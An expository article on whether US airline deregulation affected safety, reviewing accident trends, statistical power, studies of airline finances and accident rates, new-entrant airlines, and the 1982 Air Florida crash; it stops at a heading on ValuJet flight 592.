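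There may also be a limit to how far the accident rate can fall. If the 7 percent trend had continued to 2025, American airlines would now have less than one accident of any kind a year, even at the number of flights they made in the 1990s. But the official definition of an accident covers much more than crashes. Boeing lists 36 accidents to large jets worldwide in 2025, 18 involving US airlines. Only two of the 18 killed anyone. In four, the tail struck the runway, and in others the aircraft hit another on the ground or a sudden manoeuvre seriously injured one person. Better engines and radar do little to prevent events like these.

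Later figures support this explanation. Scheduled large airlines had 2.6 accidents per million departures in 2009, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), and Part 121 airlines had 3.1 in 2014, according to another Flight Safety Foundation article. The rate had hardly changed in over thirty years, although the airlines had replaced most of the fleet. But fatal accidents became much rarer. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020), large airlines had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000, or 12.5 percent of all their accidents, and 23 from 2001 to 2017, or 4.1 percent. Those shares imply about 560 or 570 accidents in each period, so a flat overall accident rate can mask a large drop in fatal accidents.

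Fatal accidents also stopped becoming rarer in the 1980s. In Savage's figures, the fatal accident rate per departure fell by 7.9 percent a year in the 1970s and rose by 0.6 percent a year in the 1980s. Tail strikes cannot account for this change, which is awkward for defenders of deregulation. Whether the change means anything depends on how much a few crashes can affect the rate.

### How large an effect would go unnoticed?

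In the mid-1990s large airlines had 0.34 fatal accidents per million departures and made roughly 7 million departures a year. At that rate they would have about 24 fatal accidents in ten years. If such accidents happen independently and at random, the ten-year count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 4.9, the square root of 24. A decade with 19 fatal accidents and one with 29 could therefore easily have the same underlying risk.

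Suppose deregulation made fatal accidents 20 percent more common. The expected number in a decade would rise from about 24 to 29, which is within the normal range of chance. To keep the risk of a false alarm to no more than one in twenty, a researcher would need to see at least 33 fatal accidents before concluding that the rate had gone up, and the chance of seeing that many would be less than one in four. The rate would have to rise by nearly 60 percent for the researcher to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a 20 percent rise as reliably would take about 70 years.

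Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the researcher knows exactly what the rate would have been without deregulation. Total accidents are much more informative. At 2.98 per million departures, about 209 accidents would be expected in ten years, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a 20 percent rise would add 42 and stand out clearly. Random variation is very unlikely to produce a gap of that size, which is the best statistical argument for taking the levelling-off in Savage's accident line seriously. It doesn't show that the line was the right comparison, however. People care more about fatal accidents, but a finding of "no effect" on them is compatible with an increase that would have killed many passengers.

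### The missing control group

A direct test of the Act would compare deregulated airlines with similar airlines that were still regulated, but Congress deregulated domestic flying for every airline at the same time. Other conditions also changed. A recession hit the airlines in the early 1980s, and in 1981 the government fired most of its air traffic controllers for striking. The CAB's controls ended gradually, so even a large effect from the Act probably wouldn't appear as a sharp break in any one year.

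The charter and single-state airlines, which the CAB had largely left alone, are a poor comparison because there were few of them and their accident rates are erratic. Oster reports that they had 5.89 fatal accidents per million departures in 1970–78, almost 13 times the rate of the established airlines, and 0.50 in 1979–85. A few crashes over a small number of flights can produce a swing that large, so it is weak evidence about the effects of regulation or deregulation. Foreign airlines that stayed under government control for longer are another possible comparison, but they flew different aircraft from different airports under different safety rules (see "Are low-cost airlines in other countries less safe?").

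None of these trend studies has a control group, so Rose, Kanafani and Keeler, and Savage all compare the industry with its own past. This works only if the past was a good guide to what came next, but the earlier improvement came partly from the introduction of jets, which could happen only once. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, looked instead at insurance premiums, because insurers lose money if they misjudge risk. McKenzie reports their estimate that premiums were 22 percent lower than they would have been without deregulation. That figure also depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

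Savage also separately estimated the effect of each way deregulation might have caused deaths, such as new airlines or the switch to commuter aircraft, and added the results. This method can detect effects too small to show up in the national totals, but the sum leaves out any cause he did not include.

### From the 1990s to 2025

Flying has become far safer since Savage wrote. MIT's *Study* (2024), a university news article, describes work by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra on deaths per passenger boarding worldwide. The middle column converts their odds into deaths per million boardings:

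| Period | Deaths per million boardings, worldwide | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 2.86 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1.33 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 0.77 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 0.37 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 0.13 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 0.07 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7 percent a year, which halves it every decade. Rose measured a decline close to that for American accidents between 1955 and 1986, although she counted accidents per departure, not deaths. In the safest group of countries, which includes the United States, the risk in 2018–22 was about 1 in 80 million. Barnett and Higgins put the risk on American domestic jets at 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Barnett credits collision-avoidance equipment, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and NTSB. Oster also points to better equipment and pilot training. Airlines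 around the world use the same aircraft and much of the same equipment, so it makes sense that safety improved nearly everywhere. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of one country's economic law.

Airlines had a bad year in 2025. In January, a PSA Airlines regional jet flying into Washington collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 64 people on the jet and three in the helicopter. In November, an engine came off a UPS cargo aircraft during takeoff from Louisville, and 14 people died, 11 of them on the ground. The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, compared with 244 in 2024. An Air India crash in June and the PSA collision accounted for more than 77 percent of the 2025 deaths (IATA, 2026). IATA's measure of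 fatality risk for North American airlines rose to 0.21 per million flights in 2025, after being zero since 2020. Two or three crashes can raise the figures this much, so 2025 alone is no more evidence of a new trend than 1980, a year without a passenger death.

Changes in definition make these numbers hard to join to the older series. IATA (2025) reported 1.20 accidents per million flights for North American airlines in 2024, then raised the figure to 1.49 a year later with a revised definition and better data. *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025* (Goytia, 2026) reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, put the 2025 world rate at 2.2 accidents per million departures. Boeing's 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures come to about 1.1 per million, but Boeing counts only large jets and left out the Air India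 crash because investigators had not yet classified its cause. The official American tables, in the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews*, still ended at 2024 when the board updated the page in April 2026. The board also excludes intentional acts such as terrorism from its accident rates, so deaths in the September 2001 hijackings do not affect them.

The later record counts heavily against the critics' warning that crashes would come once airlines had used up their margin of safety. Oster recounts that a presidential commission reported in 1988 that it had found no support for this. The flat accident rate that Savage describes and the crashes of 1994–96 might have looked like the start of it, but fatal accidents then became much rarer for two decades, while the government still left fares and routes to the market. If the margin was shrinking, something else more than made up for it.

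More years of data do not help measure whether the safety record would have been better without deregulation. By 2025, the effects of the 1978 Act are mixed with those of stricter rules for small aircraft, several rounds of mergers, and equipment that did not exist when Congress voted. Nobody can tell whether an industry still under CAB control would have bought that equipment earlier or later than airlines actually did. To learn more, economists had to compare airlines with one another, starting with those that were losing money and those that were not.

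## Do airlines in financial trouble have more accidents?

Most researchers who have studied this question have found that less profitable airlines have somewhat more accidents, at least among small and medium-sized airlines. Several studies found no effect.

The first results did not support the critics. Devra Golbe, who had helped develop the limited-liability theory, tested the link in 1986 with data from before deregulation. According to Savage, she found that more profitable airlines had slightly more crashes, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Rose thought Golbe and others who had studied that period had too little data, because they used short runs of years and only the domestic flights of the "trunk" airlines, the large carriers that had dominated the regulated industry.

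### Rose's study

Rose gathered data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, including nine that entered scheduled interstate service after 1978. Many of the 35 existed for only part of the period, so her data cover 726 airline-years and roughly 980 accidents. She measured financial health by operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue. An airline that takes in $1 billion and spends $950 million on its operations has a margin of 5 percent.

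She modelled the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year as:

expected accidents = D × exp(B0 + YEAR + B1 × MARGIN + B2 × STAGE + B3 × EXPER + B4 × INTL + B5 × ALASKA)

D is the airline's departures in thousands, and everything after it is the accident rate per thousand departures. Because of the exponential, B1 is roughly the percentage change in the accident rate for each extra point of margin, so a value of −1 means the rate falls by about 1 percent. YEAR is a separate constant for each year, which accounts for anything that changed the risk for all airlines at once, such as better radar. The remaining terms adjust for the average length of the airline's flights, the miles it had already flown, its share of international departures, and whether it was based in Alaska. Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere.

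MARGIN is the previous year's operating margin. Rose used the previous year partly because she expected finances to affect safety with a delay. Crashes also cost money, so if she had used the same year's margin, losses caused by a crash would have looked like a cause of it.

Her estimate of B1 was −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. This means that a rise in margin of one standard deviation, or 7.6 percentage points, lowers the expected accident rate by about 7 percent. For an airline with the average accident rate of 1981–86, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of such a rise runs from about 14 percent fewer accidents to very slightly more, so the estimate is significant at the 10 percent level but narrowly misses the usual 5 percent level. William Evans, who studied 105 airlines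 from 1970 to 1987, got nearly the same figure with even less precision.

An effect this small can't be seen at any one airline. An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year has a 71 percent chance of an accident-free year at the higher accident rate and a 73 percent chance at the lower one. Golbe could easily have missed the effect.

### Money or good management?

Profits and safety could go together without either causing the other if some airlines have managers who are good at both and others have managers who are bad at both. Rose tested this by adding a fixed effect for each airline, which means comparing an airline only with its own average. Her estimate therefore depends on whether an airline has more accidents than usual after years when its profits were lower than usual, not on steady differences between airlines.

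With fixed effects, the estimated link between profits and safety became stronger and more precise, which Rose took as strong evidence against the good-managers explanation. But fixed effects don't control for changes within an airline over time. For example, an airline that expands too fast might lose money and also use inexperienced pilots, and the losses would then look like the cause of the accidents.

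Rose also estimated the effect separately for three sizes of airline. The last column below shows the change in accidents after margins fall by 10 points, calculated from her fixed-effects coefficients.

| Average departures a year | Airlines | B1, basic model (standard error) | B1, fixed effects (standard error) | Change in accidents after a 10-point fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | −2.28 (1.88) | −2.78 (0.94) | +32% |
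| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −0.85 (0.81) | −1.80 (0.64) | +20% |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | 0.02 (0.99) | −0.69 (0.58) | +7%, within the range of chance |

Rose found no clear effect of finances on accidents at the six largest airlines (American, Delta, Eastern, TWA, United and USAir), which may be another reason why Golbe found no link among the trunk airlines. Rose suggested that the biggest airlines can borrow more easily in bad years, and that the FAA may watch them more closely because they have enough flights for a bad safety record to be noticeable. Smaller airlines may have more freedom to cut back on safety. But the estimates in her basic model are so imprecise that she could not reject the possibility that the effect was the same for airlines of every size.

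### Incidents

To get more data, Rose turned to incidents. The airlines she studied reported 87 incidents per million departures in 1981–86, compared with about three accidents per million. She used data on 26 airlines, with fixed effects for both airlines and years.

At small airlines, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents, and at medium-sized airlines with 2 to 3 percent fewer. At that rate, a medium-sized airline whose margin fell by 10 points would report at least a fifth more incidents. At the largest airlines, however, higher profits were associated with slightly more incidents. This time Rose could firmly reject the hypothesis that the relationship was the same for airlines of all sizes.

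Reporting habits could distort these results, since a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one and so look more dangerous. If struggling airlines reported a smaller share of their incidents, the true effect at small and medium-sized airlines would be larger than Rose estimated. The same bias might explain her odd result for the large airlines, where the profitable ones may have reported more. Some of the counts are certainly wrong. International flights had only 1 to 5 percent of the incidents that Rose would have expected on similar domestic flights, and she suspected that the FAA rarely heard about events abroad.

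Rose's results for other financial measures were less clear. Small airlines with more working capital reported more incidents, even though they should have been less short of cash, and she admitted that this was hard to interpret.

### Did the link hold after 1978?

Savage's main objection is that three-quarters of Rose's accident data come from before deregulation. He suggests that richer airlines may have had fewer accidents in the 1960s and 1970s because they could buy the safer second-generation jets sooner. Profits would still have paid for safety in that case, but this would be weak evidence that a struggling airline in 1985 was skimping on maintenance, as critics alleged.

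Rose had partly checked this by splitting the data into ten-year periods before and after deregulation. Higher margins went with fewer accidents in both periods, though neither had enough data to give a significant result alone, and she could not show that the effect had changed. Her incident data, which come entirely from 1981–86, are a better answer to Savage, and he accepts them as evidence that something was wrong at airlines in financial trouble.

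Savage finds it strange that this did not show up in crashes. A recession hurt the whole industry in the early 1980s, and Braniff, Continental, Eastern, Pan American, People Express and Frontier were all in serious difficulty at some point during the decade, yet accident rates stayed low. He thinks the country was "lucky" that no airline about to close had a major fatal crash in those years. Air Florida, which crashed in 1982 and went bankrupt in 1984, is at least a partial exception.

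In 1986 the Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, surveyed its members. Half thought deregulation had greatly affected safety, and almost all thought it had had some effect. Nearly 70 percent put part of the blame on financial pressure, 60 percent on the FAA and 40 percent on inexperienced managers.

The union also asked pilots about practices they could see for themselves. Every airliner has a Minimum Equipment List, which sets out what may be broken when the aircraft takes off. Ten percent of the pilots said their airline frequently pressed them to violate this list, and another 40 percent said it sometimes did. About half said their aircraft had too many deferred repairs.

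Savage says the union was not a neutral pollster because it disliked deregulation. He and Leon Moses therefore compared pilots at different airlines. Those whose airline had lost money between 1980 and 1985 were more likely to think that deregulation had harmed safety, and much more likely to say that their initial training had been inadequate and that maintenance had got worse. A grievance shared by all the union's members could not explain this difference. But loss-making airlines were also the most likely to cut pay and jobs, and angry pilots may judge their employer's maintenance more harshly. The survey supports Rose's incident results but is not strong evidence by itself.

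Rose pointed out that her result can't be used to argue for or against deregulation without an estimate of how much deregulation changed airlines' profits. If it lowered the average margin by three percentage points, accidents would have risen by about 3 percent by her main estimate, which is far too little for any of the trend studies to detect.

### Later studies

Economists and management researchers have repeated Rose's test many times, with more airlines and different measures of financial health. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents using zero-inflated and over-dispersed panel data* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) classifies ten studies in its review, of which six found a link between finances and safety and four did not.

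Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, applied a Poisson model like Rose's to Canadian airlines and added measures of working capital and debt, which should matter if the limited-liability theory is right. Pérez-Granja and colleagues report that Dionne's team found fewer accidents at financially stronger airlines, especially among small ones, and that higher maintenance spending was associated with better safety.

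Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal measured airlines' financial health by their bond ratings instead of their profits, and found that US airlines with better ratings had fewer mishaps between 1983 and 1998. A rating is a judgement about whether an airline will be able to pay its debts years from now, so it reflects financial distress better than one year's profit margin does. But ratings change slowly, and many small airlines have none.

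Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University (BYU), studied 133 US airlines that had 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. He compared each airline's profits with a target based on its own recent performance. According to BYU, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its target, and their likelihood fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that it was above or below. This pattern, which Madsen also found in 5,829 incidents, fits neither Rose's view nor her critics'. He thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. An airline just short of its target can reach it by saving a little on maintenance, while one far below can't and one far above doesn't need to.

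If Madsen is right, an airline with disastrous losses is among the safest, whereas limited liability would lead one to expect the opposite. Pérez-Granja and colleagues found something similar in quarterly data on 94 US passenger airlines from 1991 to 2018. Airlines in the middle half of the profit ranking could expect about 0.2 accidents every three months, compared with 0.08 for the top quarter and 0.05 for the bottom quarter. These figures are per airline, not per flight. If the biggest airlines tend to have middling margins, they would have the most accidents simply because they fly the most.

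Their other results are hard to sum up. They used one equation for the chance that an airline has no accidents in a quarter and another for how many it has otherwise. Profitable airlines were more likely to have none, but those that had accidents tended to have more of them. Only 8 percent of the quarters with an accident had more than one, so the second finding rests on few cases. In one quarter, an airline's income was 51 times its operating costs, either because of a mistake in the data or because the airline had almost stopped flying. A value that extreme can distort an estimate. More profitable airlines had fewer deaths when they had accidents, but only 11 airlines had any deaths.

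Studies of airlines worldwide mostly agree with Rose. *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry* (Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues, 2020) found fewer accidents at more profitable airlines and at those that spent more on maintenance. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024), which covered 372 airlines in 70 countries, found that airlines had fewer accidents if they had higher profits, better-qualified directors or more stable leadership.

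*Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, first estimated the effect of profits alongside other financial measures. A margin 10 points lower went with about 15 percent more accidents, slightly more than Rose's 10 percent for a fall of the same size. When the researchers added details of each airline's board and chief executive, the effect of profits shrank by nine-tenths and was no longer significant, while the effect of maintenance spending remained. Good governance may produce both profits and safety, an explanation Rose thought she had ruled out. The result may instead reflect a change in the sample. Governance data were available for so few airlines that the number of airline-years fell from 2,350 to 489, and the airlines that remained were probably larger and better run.

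To avoid the problem of management quality, Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, studied jet fuel prices, which affect all airlines and depend on the world oil market rather than on managers. Fuel makes up 20 to 30 percent of an airline's costs. Using monthly data on US Part 121 airlines from June 1990 to December 2014, he found that a 10 percent rise in the price of jet fuel led to 8 or 9 percent more accidents and serious incidents three months later. There were typically five a month, so this is about one more every two months. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market had similar effects.

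Stamolampros then asked whether the cause was managers cutting costs or employees under stress. Airlines' violations of workplace safety rules rose with fuel prices, and these violations predicted accidents. Employees' ratings of their airline on the website Glassdoor did not predict accidents, so he concluded that managers' decisions were responsible. This is the weakest part of his study, because workplace violations concern injuries to staff, not the condition of aircraft, and he had fewer than seven years of employee ratings. The fuel result is also fragile, because it is significant only when he allows a delay of exactly three months.

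He also tested competition directly, which the other researchers did not. Accidents were fewer when a few airlines held more of the market, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Study | Airlines and years | Measure of finances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golbe | US, 1952–72 | Profits | No significant link |
| Rose | 35 US, 1957–86 | Last year's operating margin | 7% fewer accidents per 7.6 points |
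| Dionne and colleagues | Canada, 1976–87 | Margin, debt, working capital | Stronger airlines safer, above all small ones |
| Noronha and Singal | US, 1983–98 | Bond ratings | Better-rated airlines safer |
| Madsen | 133 US, 1990–2007 | Distance from profit target | 7% fewer accidents per 10% from target |
| Fardnia and colleagues | 110 in 26 countries, 1990–2009 | Profitability and others | Profitable airlines safer |
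| Pérez-Granja and colleagues | 94 US, 1991–2018 | Last quarter's profit margin | Most accidents at middling margins |
| Khadivar and colleagues | Worldwide, 1990–2016 | Last year's net margin | Profitable airlines safer, until governance is added |
| Stamolampros | All US Part 121, 1990–2014 | Fuel price | 8–9% more accidents and incidents per 10% rise |

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Accidents are rare, the effect is small, and even with 30 years of data, Rose could barely distinguish it from zero. Researchers studying fewer airlines or fewer years would often miss a real effect of that size, and a few would find one with the wrong sign.

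A single airline usually has too few accidents to show whether financial trouble affects safety. Spirit Airlines, a low-cost carrier, filed for bankruptcy in November 2024 and again in August 2025, and stopped flying in May 2026. An airline with 250,000 departures a year and three accidents per million departures would average 0.75 accidents a year. If financial distress raised that rate by 15 percent, the airline would have one extra accident about every nine years. Spirit's accident record in its final year and a half therefore can't show whether its losses made it less safe.

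Profit is also an awkward measure of financial distress because an airline can raise it by cutting its training budget. If the cut causes an accident the next year, the accident follows a profitable year. This could hide a real link between financial trouble and accidents, or even reverse it. Noronha and Singal thought this might explain the mixed results, and it is a good reason to use bond ratings or fuel prices instead. It also slightly strengthens Rose's case, since she found her effect despite this problem.

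If Madsen is right that accidents are most common at airlines just meeting their profit target, higher profits would go with fewer accidents in a boom, when most airlines are above target, and with more accidents in a slump, when most are below. A straight line fitted to both periods could therefore slope up, slope down or be flat.

Researchers have also disagreed about the statistics. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the accident counts equals their mean. If accidents cluster, the variance is larger than the mean, and the model makes its results look more certain than they are. Rose tested her accident data for clustering and found none, and Khadivar and colleagues found none in theirs. Pérez-Granja and colleagues found clustering in both accidents and incidents. Rose reported no such test for her incident data, so her incident results may be less certain than they look, despite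 their very small standard errors.

Finally, the samples differ. Pérez-Granja and colleagues' ordinary Poisson model gave a coefficient of 0.970, almost exactly Rose's figure with the opposite sign. They measured profit as a share of costs, not revenue, but that cannot explain the reversal. One possible reason is that the studies cover different periods. Rose's data begin in the propeller age, when an airline with money could buy much safer aircraft, but by 1991 every large airline flew jets. Another possible reason is that Pérez-Granja and colleagues dropped any airline with less than three years of data. This removed new airlines that failed quickly, which may have been the most dangerous.

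Rose's finding has held up fairly well for small and medium-sized airlines. Researchers have found a relationship in the same direction in Canada and in two worldwide samples, and when using measures that don't depend on one year's profits. The evidence is weak for the largest airlines, which carry most passengers.

### How many deaths?

Savage used Rose's estimate to work out how many people financial distress might have killed. In the mid-1990s, airlines that had recently been in Chapter 11 made about 960,000 departures a year. Large airlines averaged 17.7 deaths per million departures in 1992–96, so about 17 deaths a year would be normal for that much flying. Savage assumed that these airlines had margins two standard deviations, or about 15 points, below the average. By Rose's estimate, that raises the accident rate by 14.8 percent, which comes to 2.5 extra deaths a year.

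He called the estimate crude. It assumes that deaths rise in proportion to accidents, and the death rate he used includes the unusual run of crashes in 1994–96. The uncertainty in Rose's coefficient alone gives a range from no extra deaths to about six a year. Her fixed-effects figure for medium-sized airlines would give about five extra deaths a year.

Savage also attributed all of these deaths to deregulation, although airlines had bad years under the CAB as well. That makes his figure too high. On the other hand, he left out airlines that were losing money but had not filed for bankruptcy, and by Rose's estimate they would have had more accidents too.

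## Were the new airlines less safe than the established ones?

In the 1980s, the new jet airlines had about the same overall accident rate as the established ones, but their passengers were about twelve times as likely to die on a given flight, almost entirely because of two crashes. In the early 1990s, another group of new airlines had about 50 percent more accidents and incidents per departure than established airlines, a finding based on much more data.

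### The first newcomers

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new entrants with 20 established airlines for 1982–85. According to Savage, they looked at maintenance spending, FAA inspection results, accidents, and near midair collisions. They could not show that the new airlines were worse on any of these. McKenzie reports that the new airlines' accident rate was higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near midair collisions.

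Some of these measures are hard to interpret. An airline may spend more on maintenance because its aircraft are older and need more work. Rose notes that the new airlines may have reported a smaller share of their near midair collisions. She also suggests that accident rates varied so much among the 25 new airlines that a real difference between them and the established airlines would have been hard to detect.

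In a study of 105 airlines, William Evans found that new entrants had less than half the accident rate of established airlines, other things being equal. He got the same result whether he counted only brand-new airlines as entrants or also included former charter and single-state airlines. He thought the FAA might have been watching newly certified airlines more closely. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn compared established airlines with all other jet airlines for 1979–85 and found no significant difference on five of six measures. The exception was the fatal accident rate, which was 0.90 per million departures for the other airlines and 0.22 for the established ones.

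### Twelve times the risk

Barnett and Higgins found the same gap in deaths. They measured "death risk per flight", the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. They added up the proportion of passengers killed in each crash and divided the total by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, and one that kills 2 of 196 passengers counts as 0.01.

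Rose gives their results for 1979–86 as 1 in 870,000 for 19 new airlines and 1 in 11.8 million for established ones. That is a ratio of nearly 14, although Barnett and Higgins themselves put it at 12. An earlier version of the work, Higgins's MIT thesis *Airline Safety: A Comparative Analysis* (1987), which Barnett supervised, gives figures for each of 17 new airlines:

| New airline | Flights, 1979–86 | Passengers killed | Contribution to risk |
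|---|---|---|---|
| Air Florida | 180,286 | 70 of 74 | 0.95 |
| Midwest Express | 11,435 | 31 of 31 | 1.00 |
| World Airways | 44,562 | 2 of 196 | 0.01 |
| People Express | 523,311 | none | 0 |
| New York Air | 232,357 | none | 0 |
| The other twelve | 680,475 | none | 0 |

Higgins calculated how likely the two major crashes were if the new airlines had been as safe as the established ones. The new airlines' 1.67 million flights should then have produced an average of 0.158 crashes that killed everyone aboard, so the chance of two or more was about 1 percent. With only one crash, the new airlines' risk would still have been six times that of the established ones, but the result would have been unremarkable because the chance of at least one was about 15 percent. Higgins left out an Arrow Air crash in December 1985 because it was a military charter. Including it would have lowered the probability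 to about a tenth of 1 percent.

She also warned that there were too few crashes to tell whether the new airlines were all equally safe. Fourteen of the 17 had no passenger deaths, including People Express, which made the most flights.

Barnett and Higgins concluded that the new airlines had cut the recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half. That figure seems to depend on measuring progress in flights per death, which rose from 2.5 million to 7.4 million for all domestic jets but to 11.8 million for established airlines alone. If progress is measured by risk instead, the new airlines reduced it by only about a sixth. A passenger's chance of dying fell from 0.40 to 0.14 per million flights for the whole industry and to 0.08 for the established airlines.

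All three crashes happened in the years Kanafani and Keeler studied, but the two pairs of researchers reached different conclusions because they measured different things. The new airlines also made too few flights for even the accident count to settle the question. At the typical rate of about 3.4 accidents per million departures, the 1.67 million flights in Higgins's data would produce about six accidents. If the new airlines' true rate had been twice as high, a researcher would have had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting the difference.

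Rose found some evidence that more experienced airlines were safer. Airlines that had flown more miles had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, but not clearly fewer accidents overall. This fits the pattern for new airlines, although most of her data came from older ones. Oster and Zorn also found that the newer group had 0.60 pilot-error accidents per million departures, compared with 0.16 for the largest established airlines. The newer group's pilots may have had less experience or training, but the difference must be based on a handful of accidents.

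### The newcomers of the 1990s

Savage compared the next group of new airlines with established ones for 1991–95, using rates per 100,000 departures. He counted accidents and incidents together, and separately counted pilot deviations, in which a pilot breaks an air traffic rule, for example by leaving the assigned altitude.

| 1991–95 (Savage) | Departures a year | Accidents and incidents | Near midair collisions | Pilot deviations |
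|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established jet airlines | 5,800,000 | 5.05 | 0.99 | 2.46 |
| New entrant jet airlines | 145,000 | 7.59 | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| Commuter airlines under Part 121 | 840,000 | 2.38 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

All the differences are statistically significant. The new airlines had about 55 accidents and incidents in the five years. At the established airlines' rate, they would have had about 37. However, their pilots broke fewer air traffic rules, which does not suggest general carelessness. Savage warns that the new airlines' higher rate of near midair collisions may reflect where they flew, and that an airline in a near collision may not be to blame. He calls his analysis quick because he compared averages without adjusting for aircraft type, routes or finances.

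*Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, compared airlines in their first five years with older ones for 1990–94. It treated an airline as large if its aircraft had more than 30 seats. The rates are again per 100,000 departures.

| 1990–94 (GAO) | New large | Established large | New commuter | Established commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
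| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.50 | 5.13 | 7.61 | 5.80 |
| FAA enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

New commuter airlines had almost the same accident rate as established ones, while new large airlines had more than four times the rate of established large airlines. But the new large airlines made only about 300,000 flights in the five years and had about four accidents, at three of the 29 airlines. At the established airlines' rate, they would have had about one accident, and the probability of four would have been roughly 1 percent. Still, one accident fewer would have lowered their rate by about a quarter.

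The evidence for a gap in incidents is stronger. New large airlines had 34 incidents, but would have had about 15 at the established airlines' rate. The enforcement figures are the least reliable, because FAA inspectors visited new large airlines about three times as often per departure, which gave them more chances to find violations. A third of the new large airlines also accounted for three-quarters of the enforcement actions against the group. GAO concluded that its results justified closer supervision of new airlines but did not show that those airlines were unsafe.

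Inexperience alone does not seem to explain the gap, because the new airlines' incident rates were not highest in their first year. According to GAO's breakdown by age, the rate for new large airlines more than tripled between the first and second years, to 12.5 incidents per 100,000 departures, and the rate for new commuter airlines was highest in the third year. FAA officials told GAO that the new airlines' fleets might have grown faster than their ability to train staff and maintain aircraft. GAO added that some were short of money and that some contracted out so much work that they could lose control of it.

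### Who counts as new?

Researchers have disagreed about which airlines to count as new. Kanafani and Keeler classed Southwest as new but Pacific Southwest as established, though both were former single-state airlines. They also treated Braniff and Continental as new because both had been relaunched after bankruptcy, whereas Higgins counted them as established. Kanafani and Keeler gave Braniff and Continental each its own term in their equations so that its record would not distort the result for the rest.

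Higgins counted an existing airline as new only if its flights had grown at least fivefold since deregulation. Of the four main single-state airlines, only Air Florida qualified. The rule is reasonable, since fast growth might make an airline dangerous. But it included Air Florida, one of the two airlines responsible for her result, and excluded Southwest, which had no passenger killed in an accident until 2018.

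These choices can move a major crash from one group to the other. The Flight Safety Foundation lists ten major crashes of established airlines' domestic jets between 1975 and 1989. One was the crash of a Continental DC-9 in November 1987, which Kanafani and Keeler's classification would have assigned to the new airlines. World Airways had flown charters for years before it began scheduled service, so it was an experienced airline flying new routes. It had two accidents in 1981–85 but made so few flights that Rose calculates a rate of 51 accidents per million departures, four times the next-highest rate among the 35 airlines she studied.

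By the 1990s, Savage classed Southwest and America West as established, although each had been counted as new in an earlier study. Moving these successful airlines out of the new group changed what the comparison measured. Southwest alone made several times as many flights as the 14 airlines on Savage's new list combined, so its record would have largely determined the group's average if he had kept it there. Savage's result therefore applies to small and recent airlines, not to low-cost airlines in general. GAO avoided this problem by classifying airlines only by age.

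### Air Florida flight 90

On January 13, 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport in a snowstorm and hit the 14th Street Bridge. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people aboard and four people on the bridge (NTSB, 2022).

The NTSB concluded that the crew had not switched on the engine anti-ice system and had taken off with snow or ice on the wings. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure engine thrust, so the gauges showed more power than the engines were producing. The first officer pointed out the odd readings early enough in the takeoff to stop, but the captain continued. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot caution* reported that 45 to 50 minutes had passed since ground staff de-iced the aircraft, and that FAA rules already forbade takeoff with snow or ice on the wings.

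The NTSB listed the crew's limited experience of flying jets in winter among the contributing factors. Francis McAdams, the board member who headed the investigation, told the press that the other factors "just compounded the crew's problems", according to the Miami Herald. Deregulation could have contributed through Air Florida's growth, because an airline that increases its flights fivefold in a few years has to promote pilots quickly and send them to unfamiliar airports.

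The crash is much weaker evidence that Air Florida was cutting costs. Switching on the anti-ice system costs almost nothing, and the crew broke a rule that applied to every airline. Going back for more de-icing would have taken time and money, but the NTSB did not list pressure from the company among the causes. Ten years later, pilots at USAir, an established airline, made a similar mistake when they took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York with ice on the wings, and 27 people died. One crash can show how inexperience contributes to an accident, but not whether crews at new airlines make such mistakes more often.

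### ValuJet flight 592

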